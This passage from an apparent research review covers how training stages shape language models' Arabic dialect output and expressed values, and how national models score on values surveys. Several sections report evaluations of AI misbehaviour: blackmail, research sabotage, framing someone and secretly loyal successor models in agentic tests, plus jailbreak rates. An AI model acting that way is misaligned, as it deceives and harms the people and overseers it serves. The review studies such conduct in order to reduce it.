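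Suppose a token from Cairo has a 30 per cent probability of being Cairene. If the other 70 per cent is spread evenly over the remaining 25 varieties, which are the standard and 24 other dialects, each gets 2.8 per cent, and the dialects overlap but none dominates. If the standard instead gets 40 per cent and the 24 dialects share the last 30, at 1.25 per cent each, the standard dominates.

Dominance scores stayed close to an even share of 1/26, or 3.8 per cent, in every layer, and the standard did not stand out. A token's hidden state matched a competing variety better than its own in about 30 per cent of comparisons, and this share hardly changed from layer to layer. When Sallouh and colleagues ran the same test on distinct languages, the share rose sharply in the middle layers, so the test can detect a strong pull. Three other models, including one trained mostly on Arabic, also showed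 no strong dominance when tested on 100 sentences per variety.

The varieties overlapped heavily, with an average normalized mutual information (NMI) of about 0.1 in mGPT and 0.2 in BLOOM. Even so, a probe identified a token's variety 15 to 25 per cent of the time, four to six times better than chance. No probe could approach 100 per cent, because many words are the same in several dialects.

This is consistent with the penalty experiment. Entanglement means the standard and the dialects share directions in the hidden states, so a change to one affects the others. Dominance means the dialects lean towards the standard more than towards one another. Dialects can share many directions with the standard without leaning towards it, and a penalty that reduces this sharing could still help a model write them. The tasks also differed, since the models that Sallouh and colleagues tested only read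 sentences, while Gemma was given a sentence in one variety and had to write in another.

A preference for the standard in a model's output can begin outside its hidden states. Sallouh and colleagues list other possible sources, including the large share of standard text in the training data, preference training, and the lack of fixed spelling in the dialects, but they didn't test any of them. Spelling alone could have a large effect. Suppose a model gives a standard word a probability of 40 per cent and its dialect equivalent 60 per cent, divided equally among three spellings. A model that always writes the most likely form will choose the standard word every time, even though the dialect word is more likely overall.

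They describe their findings as exploratory, and a test that works on averages could have missed a weak pull towards the standard. But their results are evidence against the idea that a model translates dialect into the standard internally and then fails to translate back.

### Steering through neurons and directions

Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, searched two Arabic models, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-9B, for neurons that are often active for one variety of Arabic and seldom for others. These made up less than 1 per cent of the neurons in the feed-forward layers and were concentrated near the output. In ALLaM, about 70 per cent were in the last three of 32 layers. Spoken dialects shared many of their neurons with one another but few with standard Arabic. Without changing the models' weights, the researchers then multiplied the activity of the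 target dialect's neurons by two in ALLaM and by four in Fanar.

Their other method used a direction in the whole hidden state. For each dialect, they averaged the difference between the hidden states of parallel sentences,

v = average of (h_dialect − h_standard),

and added a multiple of v to one layer's hidden state while the model wrote its first 30 tokens.

The table gives scores on ADI2, the measure from the AMIYA competition that is close to zero for text in standard Arabic or the wrong dialect. The last column gives scores for models that received a written instruction to use the dialect but no steering.

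| Model, prompt and target | No steering | Neurons | Direction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian to Egyptian | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fanar, Egyptian to Egyptian | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| ALLaM, Saudi to Saudi | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Fanar, Saudi to Saudi | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| ALLaM, standard to Egyptian | – | 0 | 0.22 | – |
| Fanar, standard to Egyptian | – | 0 | 0.06 | – |

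Adjusting the selected neurons could strengthen a dialect already in the prompt, but could not produce one from a prompt in the standard. Adding the direction v could produce a dialect from such a prompt, though weakly in Fanar. Elozeiri and colleagues explain the difference by calculating that the selected neurons can produce only 5 to 21 per cent of v. Most of what distinguishes a dialect from the standard is therefore spread over many neurons.

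Steering left the weights unchanged, so both models must already have been able to write more Egyptian than they did by default. In ALLaM, steering the first 10 to 20 tokens had nearly the full effect, which suggests that much of its default depends on how a reply begins. Fanar needed steering for longer.

Reducing the activity of the standard's neurons brought no consistent improvement. This is some evidence that the standard doesn't hold the dialects back, but only modest evidence, because those neurons capture so little of the difference between the standard and the dialects. The success of the directions doesn't show whether the standard holds the dialects back, since v subtracts the standard and adds the dialect at the same time.

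Stronger dialect sometimes made the writing worse. When Elozeiri and colleagues steered Fanar towards Moroccan Arabic, native speakers found the answers more authentic but less fluent and coherent, and their average rating fell from 3.0 to 2.7 out of 5. When the researchers used Google's Gemini as a judge instead, the rating rose from 2.9 to 4.1.

### Hidden states before and after training

Among these researchers, only Elshabrawy and colleagues followed a model's hidden states while it trained on dialect. Yang, Sallouh and colleagues, and Elozeiri and colleagues studied finished models, and Khalak and colleagues compared separately pretrained models. The other studies therefore can't show whether fine-tuning brings a dialect and its standard closer together or moves them apart.

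Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, compared a model before and after further training, though the training text was standard. They continued pretraining Llama-2-7B with LoRA on German, Italian and Arabic web pages, either clean or with random spelling changes such as swapped letters. They then measured the cosine similarity between standard sentences and their dialect versions.

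| Language | Before training | After clean text | After misspelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.783 | 0.852 | 0.902 |
| Italian | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.930 |
| Arabic | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.994 |

The model's representations of dialect and standard moved closer together, and the model generally got better at understanding dialect. In one test, a classifier trained on standard German requests, such as setting an alarm, had to recognise the same kinds of request in three German dialects. Its accuracy on the dialects was 61.1 per cent with the original model's hidden states, 65.4 per cent after the model was trained on clean text and 71.2 per cent after it was trained on misspelled text. Accuracy on standard German rose from 94.2 to 95.5 per cent in both cases. But on a harder task, labelling the details of a request, the standard German score fell from 30.8 to about 28.6.

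After training on misspelled text, the dialects that had moved closest to the standard also improved most, with a correlation of 0.81. That figure appears to come from 11 dialects, seven of them Arabic. The Arabic dialects were so close to the standard at the start that they could hardly move closer, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between German and Arabic. After training on clean text, improvement did not correlate significantly with similarity to the standard.

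Moving dialect and standard closer together helped here, whereas Elshabrawy and colleagues got better results by moving them apart, probably because the tasks differ. A model can ignore the differences between dialect and standard when it recognises a request, but it has to preserve them to write in the dialect. This would also fit the finding by Painter and colleagues that understanding and writing improve at different stages of training. There may therefore be no single best distance between dialect and standard, and the same fine-tuning could help a model understand its users without improving its replies.

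Yang calculated how training on a text would change a model's weights, without training any models. If training on a dialect were largely training on the standard too, a problem in African American English should change the weights in much the same direction as its standard version. The average cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.35, lower than the 0.57 between unrelated problems in standard English. This suggests that even a closely related dialect may provide less replay of the standard than its shared vocabulary would imply. But the unrelated problems came from the same benchmark and probably shared much of their format and wording, which would raise their similarity. Deleting 15 per cent of the letters from a standard problem also reduced its similarity to the original to 0.36.

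For Galician, the evidence comparing models before and after training covers only what they predict and write. In *Continued Pretraining and Interpretability-Based Evaluation for Low-Resource Languages*, Rodríguez, Paniagua Suárez and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B on Galician mixed with Spanish, English, Catalan and Portuguese. "Interpretability" in the title refers to scores that people can easily understand, not to hidden states. They trained one version on more than 20 billion words and the others on about 350 million, with up to 35 million words of instructions added for some.

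Native speakers rated the adapted models' Galician above the original's, but each speaker rated only one model, so some of the difference may be due to how strict they were. Without instructions in the training data, the adapted models did clearly worse than the original on nearly all the Galician multiple-choice tests, despite the extra billions of words. Adding examples of question answering and of identifying names brought the scores close to the original's, while translation examples helped only with translation.

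Rodríguez and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the last word of a Galician sentence. The original Llama did well on this test, even though it wrote poor Galician. A probe of the model's hidden states could also have missed this gap between recognising the right word in context and producing good text.

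## How training stages set and change a model's values

Training on a Galician corpus teaches a model forms it has rarely seen, but few opinions are new to a pretrained model. Its pretraining text already contains arguments for and against immigration, and stories in which machines obey people or rebel against them. Training on a set of values therefore mostly changes which of these positions the model takes when a user asks. *Alignment Pretraining* varied the pretraining text, kept the later stages the same, and found a lasting effect on the model's choices. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) started from finished pretrained models, varied the later stages, and found that fine-tuning quickly settles what a model says.

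### Pretraining on text about AI

The models in *Alignment Pretraining* each had 6.9 billion parameters. They trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens that included longer and better documents. One model trained on ordinary text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most documents about AI, which made up 9 per cent of the pretraining text. For two more, they added synthetic documents, amounting to about 1 per cent of the text, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. These included news articles, research papers and film plots. The AI system chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

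The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the system's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503. All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation with DPO. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action, meaning the one that served the AI system against its developers' or users' wishes. For the last column, the prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

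| Text about AI | Covered scenarios, before SFT and DPO | Other scenarios, before SFT and DPO | Covered scenarios, after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that SFT and DPO did not remove. But the safety examples in SFT and DPO mostly concerned users who ask for dangerous or toxic material, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI system itself. The later training hardly touched these behaviors, so the result doesn't show that the effects of pretraining can withstand training in the opposite direction. On a personality questionnaire covering traits such as narcissism, the later training removed most of the differences between the models.

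The result for the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI is harder to explain, because it ended up better than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model that sees more examples of bad behaviour may represent that behaviour more distinctly, which would make it easier for later training to suppress. However, the model's score had already improved early in midtraining, while the proportion of bad examples was still the same, and the researchers have no explanation for that. Each model was trained only once.

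### Adding the documents early or late

If the earliest learning counted most, documents added late should have had less effect. The researchers tested this by adding them only during midtraining, or only during a further billion tokens at the very end, half of them synthetic and half replayed. These are the rates of misaligned choices in the covered scenarios:

| Documents | When added | Before SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO |
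|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Well-behaved AI | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Well-behaved AI | At the very end | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Badly behaved AI | Throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Badly behaved AI | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Badly behaved AI | At the very end | 73.5% | 42.6% |

Before SFT and DPO, documents added late had a larger effect in both directions than documents added throughout, even though the late versions used 500 million synthetic tokens and the full version used 5.5 billion. After SFT and DPO, adding good examples only at the very end worked as well as adding them throughout. This is evidence against a strong form of entrenchment.

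The effect of adding good examples late was less stable, though. The rate rose from 0.9 to 9.4 per cent during SFT and DPO for the model with good examples at the very end, but hardly changed for the model with good examples throughout. This is only weak evidence that values spread through pretraining are more durable, because a rate that starts near zero can hardly fall. Whether midtraining alone captures most of the benefit also depends on the prompt. It captured about 80 per cent of the full reduction when the prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, but only about half without that instruction. Because the late versions had a tenth of the data, the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

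### Measuring a change of stance

To study opinions on public questions, Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and saved them at intervals. Each saved version answered 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities to get the model's value on that topic.

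They describe a change in two ways. **Drift magnitude** is the change in the average probability of a stance s between the start t and the end t′ of a training stage:

M_s = v_s(t′) − v_s(t).

When the 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its neutral stance on immigration had a drift magnitude of 0.38, equivalent to a rise in probability from 0.40 to 0.78. **Drift time** is the fraction of training steps before the probability comes within the 95 per cent confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. It was 0.09 for this stance, so nearly all the change happened in the first tenth of training.

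The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became more supportive of immigration (by 0.15) and hardly more neutral (by 0.01). The models learned the balance of opinion in their training data, where 72.3 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach values, but WildChat's answers come from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and the models trained on them learned to do the same. Developers who use a chatbot to write dialect instructions could also change their model's opinions unintentionally.

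### Preference data and the value gap

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two widely used collections of preferred and rejected answers. They tried PPO, DPO and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, and concluded that preference optimisation changes values little or not at all. Their own figures are less uniform. These are the changes in the probability of support after training on one of the collections, UltraFeedback:

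| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

DPO hardly changed support for any of the three, though it moved some answers from neutral to opposed. But the shift of 0.27 for climate change is larger than the 0.15 that the paper counts as a clear effect of SFT on Alpaca.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to a narrow **value gap**, which means that the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar stances. The DPO loss for one pair shows why this matters:

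L = −log σ(β·[log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))]).

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π_ref is that probability before this stage, β is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If both answers support immigration and the preferred one is merely clearer, training can lower the loss by making the model write more clearly, without changing its stance.

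To widen the gap, they generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting answer was preferred, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO did not raise it. When the opposing answer was preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because few of its answers had opposed immigration before.

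The wide gap made a clear difference for DPO, but the other two methods moved support for immigration no more than they had with ordinary data, though the starting models may have differed. PPO penalizes departures from the model that SFT produced, and the stance moved more when Bhatia and colleagues weakened this penalty. Whether preference training can change a value therefore depends on a setting the developer chooses as well as on the data.

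### Why fast fine-tuning doesn't prove overwriting

Bhatia and colleagues deliberately excluded pretraining from their study. They measured how far SFT moved a model's default answers, but didn't test whether the earlier stance was still stored. A model that has learned to answer evasively may have kept every argument it learned for and against immigration. An experiment to show that SFT overwrites what pretraining taught would need to fine-tune models with different pretraining identically, then test whether their earlier stances could be recovered.

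The results for WildChat and Alpaca are compatible with those of *Alignment Pretraining*. Both datasets contained answers on the topics in the test, and those answers changed the models' stances. The safety data in *Alignment Pretraining* mostly did not cover the test scenarios, and the effect of pretraining remained in those scenarios. Later training may set a model's values on the topics its examples cover and leave earlier tendencies in place elsewhere.

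### The same values at the start and at the end

Bhatia and colleagues refer readers to early work by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) on the role of pretraining. The full paper, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, compares early training on values with the same amount of late training on values. Minder and colleagues wrote a constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave, and had another model use it to comment on about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents. Half of the text it commented on was harmful and half harmless. The comments were in the first person, averaged 53 tokens and followed a special marker that later introduced the assistant's replies.

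The models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. The training data included the comments throughout pretraining for one model and only in the final stage for another. Both models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, with answers that expressed the values in the constitution.

In moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the early version chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the late one, and it scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the constitution. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late version ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models trained without the comments. But the late version was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training.

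The values from pretraining didn't always show. When the SFT answers came from ordinary datasets instead of expressing the constitution's values, the early version lost most of its advantage in the dilemmas. In another test, Minder and colleagues removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early version still cited that article 21 per cent as often as it did after the full SFT, while a model without the comments never cited it. SFT could not have taught the model about the article, so SFT must have brought out something the model learned in pretraining.

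They also trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of them then did worse on the value tests, though the early version still did best. All of them, including the early version, also became easier to jailbreak. The success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, depending on the model. Replaying 3,000 safety examples during the chemistry training brought the rate back to about 2 per cent and restored the value scores.

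These results favour early training, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that late training is nearly as good. The tests may account for part of the difference. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* described scenarios like those in its test, while Minder and colleagues used dilemmas less similar to their training comments. The learning rate may also matter. *Alignment Pretraining* raised it again for midtraining, but Minder and colleagues' late comments came during the final cooldown, when the rate normally falls. Early training might look better only because those late comments had less chance to change the model.

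The early version's advantage in the dilemmas was only about 4 points in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues interpret the increase to 19 points at the larger size as a sign that early training matters more at scale, but one run at each of two sizes can't establish a trend. They also conclude that later training cannot install values that pretraining didn't teach. This goes beyond their evidence, because web text contains some version of almost any value and they compared ways of strengthening one set of values.

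### Value training outside its training cases

A model can behave well in the situations it was trained on and badly in others, so a good score may be weak evidence of its values in general. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this step. All three then had SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

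On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copies came out in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. In ordinary chat, the copy given good examples and the copy given bad ones mostly scored about the same, and both did as well as the third copy or better. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three averages didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make AI misbehaviour a more prominent subject for the model, which could help later training discourage it. This would also fit the odd result in *Alignment Pretraining*, where bad examples throughout pretraining led to better behaviour in the end.

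Anthropic got more encouraging results with different material in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional tests where the model works as an agent and can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
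| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where it also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas, using about a twenty-eighth as much text. It did so even though it contained only conversations and the test required the model to act. It also gave the best overall result in a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for it, and without that step the rate of misaligned actions was 19 per cent.

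Training a model on cases like those in a test can hide misbehavior that appears in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model to have the newer training.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. When the model had to act as an agent, they argue, it reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, much of it from science fiction. Unlike elasticity, this reversion requires no further training, only a new kind of prompt.

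There are two pieces of evidence. The model misbehaved more when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the name. It misbehaved less when the base model was trained on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI before the usual fine-tuning. The stories might have helped whatever the original cause of the misbehavior was, so the result with names is stronger evidence. But it leaves much of the misbehavior unexplained, because the rate was also quite high under the name Claude.

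The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent with more text, including documents about the constitution. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas the effect of OpenAI's documents largely disappeared outside the multiple-choice questions. This could be because Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour, or because its reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. The second explanation is plausible because Minder and colleagues found that values from pretraining show only after matching SFT.

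Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that earlier documents can also determine what later examples teach. They trained models on synthetic documents about a written specification of the model's behaviour, then gave them identical fine-tuning. Two models could end up with different values, depending on the specification. The same answers about family duty, for example, could teach one model respect for parents and another obedience to authority. It may therefore be impossible to attribute a value to a single training stage.

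Anthropic's successes have not settled how widely such training generalises. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment, not an experimental result, but it comes from the company that reported some of the best results. A developer who trains a model on a community's values through questions and answers should therefore also test it on other tasks, such as drafting a letter to a relative or planning a family's budget.

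## Surveys of models adapted to a country's language or values

Companies and governments outside the United States are building their own language models, partly because they hope the models will reflect local values as well as write the local language. Researchers test this by giving the models opinion surveys and comparing their answers with people's answers. Most use the World Values Survey (WVS), which asks people around the world about religion, family, politics and morals. Its seventh wave surveyed 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022.

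### How a model gets a place on the map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used answers to ten of the survey's questions to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from survival values to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. A country sits closer to the self-expression end when more of its people trust others, sign petitions and accept homosexuality, and closer to the traditional end when more of them are very proud of their nation and consider God very important in their lives.

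To place a country, researchers average its people's answers to each question and apply principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers on which countries differ most. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, did this for 88 countries and rescaled the first two components, P₁ and P₂, to fit the published map:

x = 1.81·P₁ + 0.38 and y = 1.61·P₂ − 0.01.

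A higher x means stronger self-expression values, and a higher y means stronger secular-rational values. Researchers place a model on the map by asking it the same ten questions, usually many times with slightly different instructions, and treating its average answers like a country's. The map uses only averages, so a country whose people disagree can land on the same point as one whose people agree.

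### Models built for India

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested six models built for Indian languages and six global ones. When asked the map questions in English without any mention of India, every Indian model landed further from India on the map than the United States is. The average American's answers would therefore be a better guide to Indian values than any of these models' answers. The models' answers don't necessarily resemble Americans' answers, because a model can be far from both countries.

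A second test compared the two countries directly. It used 94 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys on which Indians and Americans differ, and scored each model's tilt on each question as

t = (S(model, India) − S(model, US)) / (1 − S(India, US)).

S measures how similar two sets of answers are, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. The tilt score is 1 for a model that reproduces the Indian answers exactly and −1 for one that reproduces the American answers. No Indian model tilted significantly towards India. Sarvam-M, which had come closest to India on the map, averaged −0.22. Asking the questions in Hindi changed the Indian models' tilt scores by only 0.06 on average.

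One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Thirty per cent of Indians answered "very good" and 17 per cent "very bad". Among Americans, the figures were 4 and 63 per cent. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent. This counts as a tilt towards the United States under the formula, but Americans are much more divided than the model. Part of the American tilt may therefore come from models putting nearly all their probability on one answer, which happens to be the most common one among Americans.

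Sarvam-M started from a model by the French company Mistral, so comparing them gives some idea of what the Indian training changed. Mistral's model was closer to India on the map than Sarvam-M and tilted less towards the United States. It also answered 61 per cent of questions about Indian etiquette correctly, compared with 35 per cent for Sarvam-M. However, the test had only 29 Indian questions, each with the options yes, no or neither, and Sarvam-M scored four points higher than Mistral's model on American etiquette. Both changes could have occurred because the training made the model favour one of the options. On factual questions about Indian customs, Mistral's model scored 81 per cent and Sarvam-M scored 79 per cent, a difference of about one question in 46.

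Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the training data causes the problem. The developers of at least three of the Indian models machine-translated English instructions into Hindi or other Indian languages and added little original Indian text. Bhatia and colleagues found that models pick up the balance of opinion in their fine-tuning data, so translated instructions could teach American attitudes in Hindi. The American tilt would then not show that values from pretraining survived, because fine-tuning could have taught them again.

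In one experiment, 115 Indian participants wrote short essays with or without help from a model. When they wrote about food or a public figure, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, including pizza and Oprah Winfrey. For a participant whose favourite festival was India's Independence Day, it suggested a barbecue. When the system prompt mentioned that the user was Indian, every first suggestion was Indian, although the descriptions that followed were still generic or exotic. Sarvam-M had therefore learned Indian examples but rarely suggested them by default.

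### Models built in China

The Chinese government requires models developed in the country to reflect socialist values. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. The models also answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The researchers standardised each set of ratings to compare which actions a person or model judged more leniently than other actions, not how lenient either was overall.

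All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the WVS questions, Haslett and colleagues scored similarity from −1 to 1. The models' average similarity to a Chinese respondent was 0.30 lower than to an American one, even though the comparison with Chinese respondents used answers the models had given in Chinese. The gap was similar for Chinese and American models, at about 0.29 and 0.32. Telling a model it was Chinese made its answers only slightly more like those of Chinese respondents.

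A few questions contributed most to the gap. The models and the American respondents rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits as less justifiable. This comparison leaves out five of the 20 models because they refused to answer some WVS questions.

The result for the moral foundations is harder to interpret. Even the Chinese respondents' average answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, probably because the Americans agreed with one another more. The measure therefore somewhat favours the American group, although the difference in similarity was much larger for every model than for the Chinese average. On the WVS questions, the Chinese average was closer to Chinese people, as it should be.

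Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the cause, because the companies don't publish their training data. They suggest that about half of web text is in English, that some Chinese developers may have trained on the output of American models, and that training for harmlessness may favour the concern for care that Americans rated highest. Their comparison, unlike the Indian one, doesn't include an earlier version of the same model, so it can't show whether training in China changed anything.

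Some evidence points the other way. *Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 and the Chinese ERNIE Bot each reflected the dominant norms of the country that produced it. Shahid suggests that a model's origin matters only when its training data is largely separate from the Western web. In Shahid's own comparison, Falcon3-7B, built in Abu Dhabi, described the Middle East in more Orientalist terms than GPT-4 did. However, Falcon is probably also much smaller, and another AI model scored the descriptions.

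### A short questionnaire as a rival explanation

Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models, including AceGPT-7B, which had further training on Arabic text. They couldn't place AceGPT on the map because it never answered the question about national pride. When they substituted a neutral answer as an illustration, the model fell nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. Every model they could place, including three Chinese Qwen models, fell well inside the self-expressive half of the map.

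If training data determined these positions, models trained on Arabic or Chinese text should have moved towards Arab countries or China. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore propose that the Western pattern comes less from the training data than from the test, in which researchers put ten questions to a model in English and reduce the answers to two numbers. They also measured how reliable the answers are. For each model and question they calculated

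N = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

The first term is the standard deviation of a model's answers when only the random seed changes, and the second is the same measure when the wording of the instructions changes. The denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. If a model's rating varied by 0.5 between seeds and 1.0 between prompts, while the models' averages varied by 1.2, N would be 1.25 and the noise would be larger than the differences between models. N exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. A friendly or combative system prompt moved one model by 2.4 map units, about as far as some countries are from each other.

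This is a serious problem for claims about small differences, such as whether Sarvam-M or its Mistral predecessor is closer to India, but a weaker objection to the pattern all the models share. When models agree with one another, σ_culture is small and N is large, even if they are all far from Arab or Chinese values. Random noise would also be unlikely to put every model in the same half of the map.

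Given the other two studies, a short questionnaire in English is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Haslett and colleagues used 55 questions and found the American pattern in Chinese as well as English. Agarwal and colleagues used 94 and found little change in Hindi, although several of their models followed Hindi instructions poorly. But all three studies used questions with a fixed set of answers, and an Arabic model might express different values in a long conversation in Arabic.

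Refusals are another difficulty. Llama-3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the instructions, and these questions are among those that separate cultures most clearly. Agarwal and colleagues added an instruction forbidding refusal, which let them place the model on the map, but users may never see the model express that position.

### Fine-tuning on religious texts and news

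In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) did early work on how fine-tuning shifts the values a model expresses. They turned 237 WVS questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "It is … to do interesting work", in 13 languages. They then checked whether mT5, a multilingual model, assigned a higher probability to "important" or "unimportant". The version they studied most closely has 300 million parameters.

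Fine-tuning on 2,000 sentences from the Bible or the Quran changed between 9 and 43 per cent of the answers, depending on the languages, while fine-tuning on Wikipedia and news articles changed between 7 and 35 per cent. Neither the source of the text nor the training language mattered much. Only 14 per cent of the changes occurred with just one of the four training languages. The content had some influence, because the two holy books differed most in their effect on questions about religion.

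If the model had adopted the values in its training text, religious texts should have changed many more answers than an encyclopaedia. A simpler explanation for most of the changes is that the model had given the two words nearly equal probabilities, so almost any training could reverse their order. Choenni and colleagues similarly speculate that the model's confidence in its values varies by language. An answer that changes this easily is weak evidence that the model had a value to overwrite.

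### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Training directly on survey answers ought to have a clearer effect. For *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate LoRA adapter on the WVS answers of each of ten cultures, such as Korean or Turkish. They had every adapter judge whether texts from each culture were offensive. The Korean adapter should do best on Korean texts, so they divided its score on those texts by the best score any adapter got on them. If the Korean adapter scored 30 and the best adapter scored 40, the result for Korean would be 0.75. Their measure of distinctiveness is the average of these results over all ten cultures.

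| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey answers and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey answers and descriptions of norms | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Survey answers alone worked poorly for Llama. Adding descriptions of everyday norms, such as how to behave as a dinner guest, helped all three models, though the gain was small for Gemma and Qwen. It also raised Llama's average score for judging offensiveness from 29.6 to 40.9. One reason may be that a description shows how a value applies in a situation, while a survey answer is only a number. Adding Wikipedia as well removed the benefit.

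However, ten identical adapters would get a perfect 1 on this measure, because they would all score the same on Korean texts. Qwen's high figures may therefore mean that training hardly changed it.

Some of the improvement from survey training had little to do with culture. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the share of unusable answers, such as nonsense or replies that ignored the instructions, fell from 21.2 to 10.8 per cent. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the training mostly taught the models to follow instructions better.

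In September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried a more targeted approach. They divided WVS respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by sex, age and education. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which was not in that wave of the survey. They then asked models to answer as a member of each group how important God is in their life, from 1 to 10. They measured the distance between the model's answers and the group's as

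W = (1/9)·Σ |F(k) − G(k)|,

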